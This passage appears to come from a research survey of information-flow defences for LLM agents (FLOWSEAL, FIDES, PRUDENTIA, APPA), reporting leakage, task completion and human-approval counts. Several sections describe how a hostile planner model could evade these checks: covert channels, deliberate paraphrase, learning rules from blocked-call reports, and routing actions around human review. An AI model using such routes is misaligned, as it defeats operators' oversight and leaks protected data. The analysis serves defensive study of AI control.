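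The isolated model that does the checking never receives the conversation, so an outsider who has misled the agent can't use it to mislead the checker too. In tests against eight attacks, FLOWSEAL leaked 0% to 3.3% of the sensitive items. On three of these attacks, defences that relied on instructions to the agent leaked 13% to 90%, while FLOWSEAL leaked at most 2.3%. FLOWSEAL completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences.

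This balance depends mostly on the checker's judgement. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed every such message, the agent completed 79.4% of them, but leakage in one of the attacks rose from 0.5% to 24.9%.

The harmless tasks didn't require the agent to reveal anything sensitive, so they only measure ordinary work near secrets. A separate test covered authorised release, where the owner of the data would have consented if asked. FLOWSEAL completed only 32.7% of these disclosures, while the other defences completed 61% to 86%. FLOWSEAL's agent also asked for consent less often.

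Shim and colleagues assume that the agent is honest and that the attacker is the person asking it for information. They prove that nothing derived from a protected item reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker makes a mistake. Avoiding such mistakes would be extremely difficult if the agent were hostile. They report that the checker mainly fails on paraphrases, and a hostile agent could paraphrase deliberately or hide information in choices with no visible connection to the secret. It could also learn from each refusal, since FLOWSEAL lets a blocked agent reword its message and try again.

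### Asking people less often

If people have a limited capacity for careful decisions, a system should save it for the cases that need it. Kolluri and colleagues designed PRUDENTIA, the version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies, to do this, and they evaluate it by counting human interventions. Let v be the number of actions in a task that fail the policy check and so need a person's approval. The *human-in-the-loop load* is the sum of v over all the tasks that the agent completes. The *task completion rate at k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k, so at k = 0 it counts only tasks completed without human approval.

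The table gives the results on AgentDojo with o3-mini. The basic agent has no labels and asks before every consequential action.

| Agent | Tasks completed without intervention | Total interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic with label checks | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

Without intervention, PRUDENTIA completed nine percentage points more tasks than FIDES. With o4-mini, it reduced interventions from 36.8 to 19.2 but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

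PRUDENTIA needs fewer approvals than FIDES partly because it can ask the user to endorse data instead of approving each action. Suppose an e-mail lists ten jobs. FIDES would read the untrusted e-mail and then need approval for each job. PRUDENTIA's planner can ask the user to endorse the e-mail once, after which all ten jobs can go ahead. Only the user can grant this request. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out an equivalent request to declassify data, preferring to ask about each message, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

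The researchers ran these tests without human participants. They counted the approvals the agent would have needed and assumed that a human would grant them. The results therefore measure how often PRUDENTIA would interrupt people, but not how well people would decide what to approve.

#### When a hostile planner knows the rules

Knowing the labels and policies doesn't help PRUDENTIA's planner get past a mandatory confidentiality check, because the label still depends on everything the planner has read. Keeping the rules secret would offer little protection, since FIDES reports blocked calls and a planner could learn the rules from these reports.

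But a well-informed planner makes fewer forbidden attempts, so it gives the operator fewer warnings. It can also plan a route that avoids human review. PRUDENTIA is meant to help an honest planner do this, but a hostile one could do it by finding tools whose policies check only integrity, or by getting a single endorsement that covers many later actions. Few interventions are therefore reassuring only if the actions that skip human review are safe regardless of the planner's intentions. An operator could test this by giving a red team, people paid to attack the system, the same information that the planner has.

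### Recovering from a blocked message

Once taint tracking stops the finance agent from writing to suppliers, reading something else doesn't help, because another input can only make the label stricter. *APPA* proves this for its own system and allows three ways to resolve such a block:

- An authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or a model, permits one exact message.
- An approved program produces a cleaned version, for instance by removing confidential fields.
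- The agent reads the figures in a temporary branch of the conversation, which keeps the label of the main conversation unchanged.

The permission covers only the exact call the authority saw, and it expires after one use. A planner can't get approval for one e-mail and then send a different one, or reuse the approval to write to that supplier again. This is much safer than relabelling the data, which would affect every later message.

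A temporary branch can return its answer in a fixed format, such as a number within a set range, but someone still has to approve giving that answer a less strict label.

*APPA* checks both the context's current label and the label it will have after a call. In one of its test tasks, a single tool reads a confidential ledger and e-mails it to an outsider. A monitor that checked only the current label would allow this call, because the agent hadn't yet read the ledger.

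On 20 multi-step office tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, *APPA* completed 88% of runs. Completion fell to 35.0% without its suggestions for resolving a block, and to 56.5% without temporary branches. No attack succeeded against any of these versions, so the recovery methods raised completion without a measured loss of security. Across all its tests, the full system completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, model and instructions. Its developers designed the office tasks, so other companies may see smaller gains.

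*APPA* treats the planner as untrusted and shows that it can't forge a permission or exceed what an authority may grant. Covert channels from a malicious model are outside its scope. A single-use permission can therefore ensure that the supplier gets exactly the e-mail the manager approved, but it doesn't prevent the planner from hiding information in that e-mail.

### What strictness costs

Kolluri and colleagues report that fixed, rule-based defences have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the comparison is unfair because the restricted agent gets no human help, while the ordinary agent never has to ask for approval. With o3-mini, the ordinary agent would complete only about a quarter of the tasks unaided if it had to ask before every consequential action. By that standard, label checks let an agent do more without human help.

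The 30% figure comes mostly from rules against outside influence, so it also doesn't measure how much containing a hostile model would limit useful work. Containing one requires strict confidentiality rules on everything that leaves, and nobody has measured their effect across a realistic mix of office or research work. That effect depends mainly on how often a task requires the agent to read a secret and then write to someone who isn't allowed to know it.

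Many tasks never require releasing restricted information, so strict confinement hinders them little. An agent can summarise confidential contracts for their owner, who already has access to them. A coding agent can read private source code and write its changes to the same private repository, although it may need a local copy of any software it would otherwise download. Confinement also has little effect on tasks that don't depend on the restricted data. On WASP, where agents only had to post a comment or vote for a post, PRUDENTIA needed no human approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the unprotected agent with every model and website.

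Strict rules hinder negotiation, customer support and publishing research, where what the agent tells outsiders has to depend on secret information. Users may also disable strict checks if they can. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled. An operator who expects a hostile model should therefore prevent users from disabling confidentiality checks, and apply the strictest rules only to data that justifies the inconvenience.

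The finance agent, for example, could answer routine payment questions through the form, in a run that never had access to the sales figures. An employee would write the few replies that depend on those figures. That takes more time than clicking "approve", but the model no longer chooses the wording of those replies.
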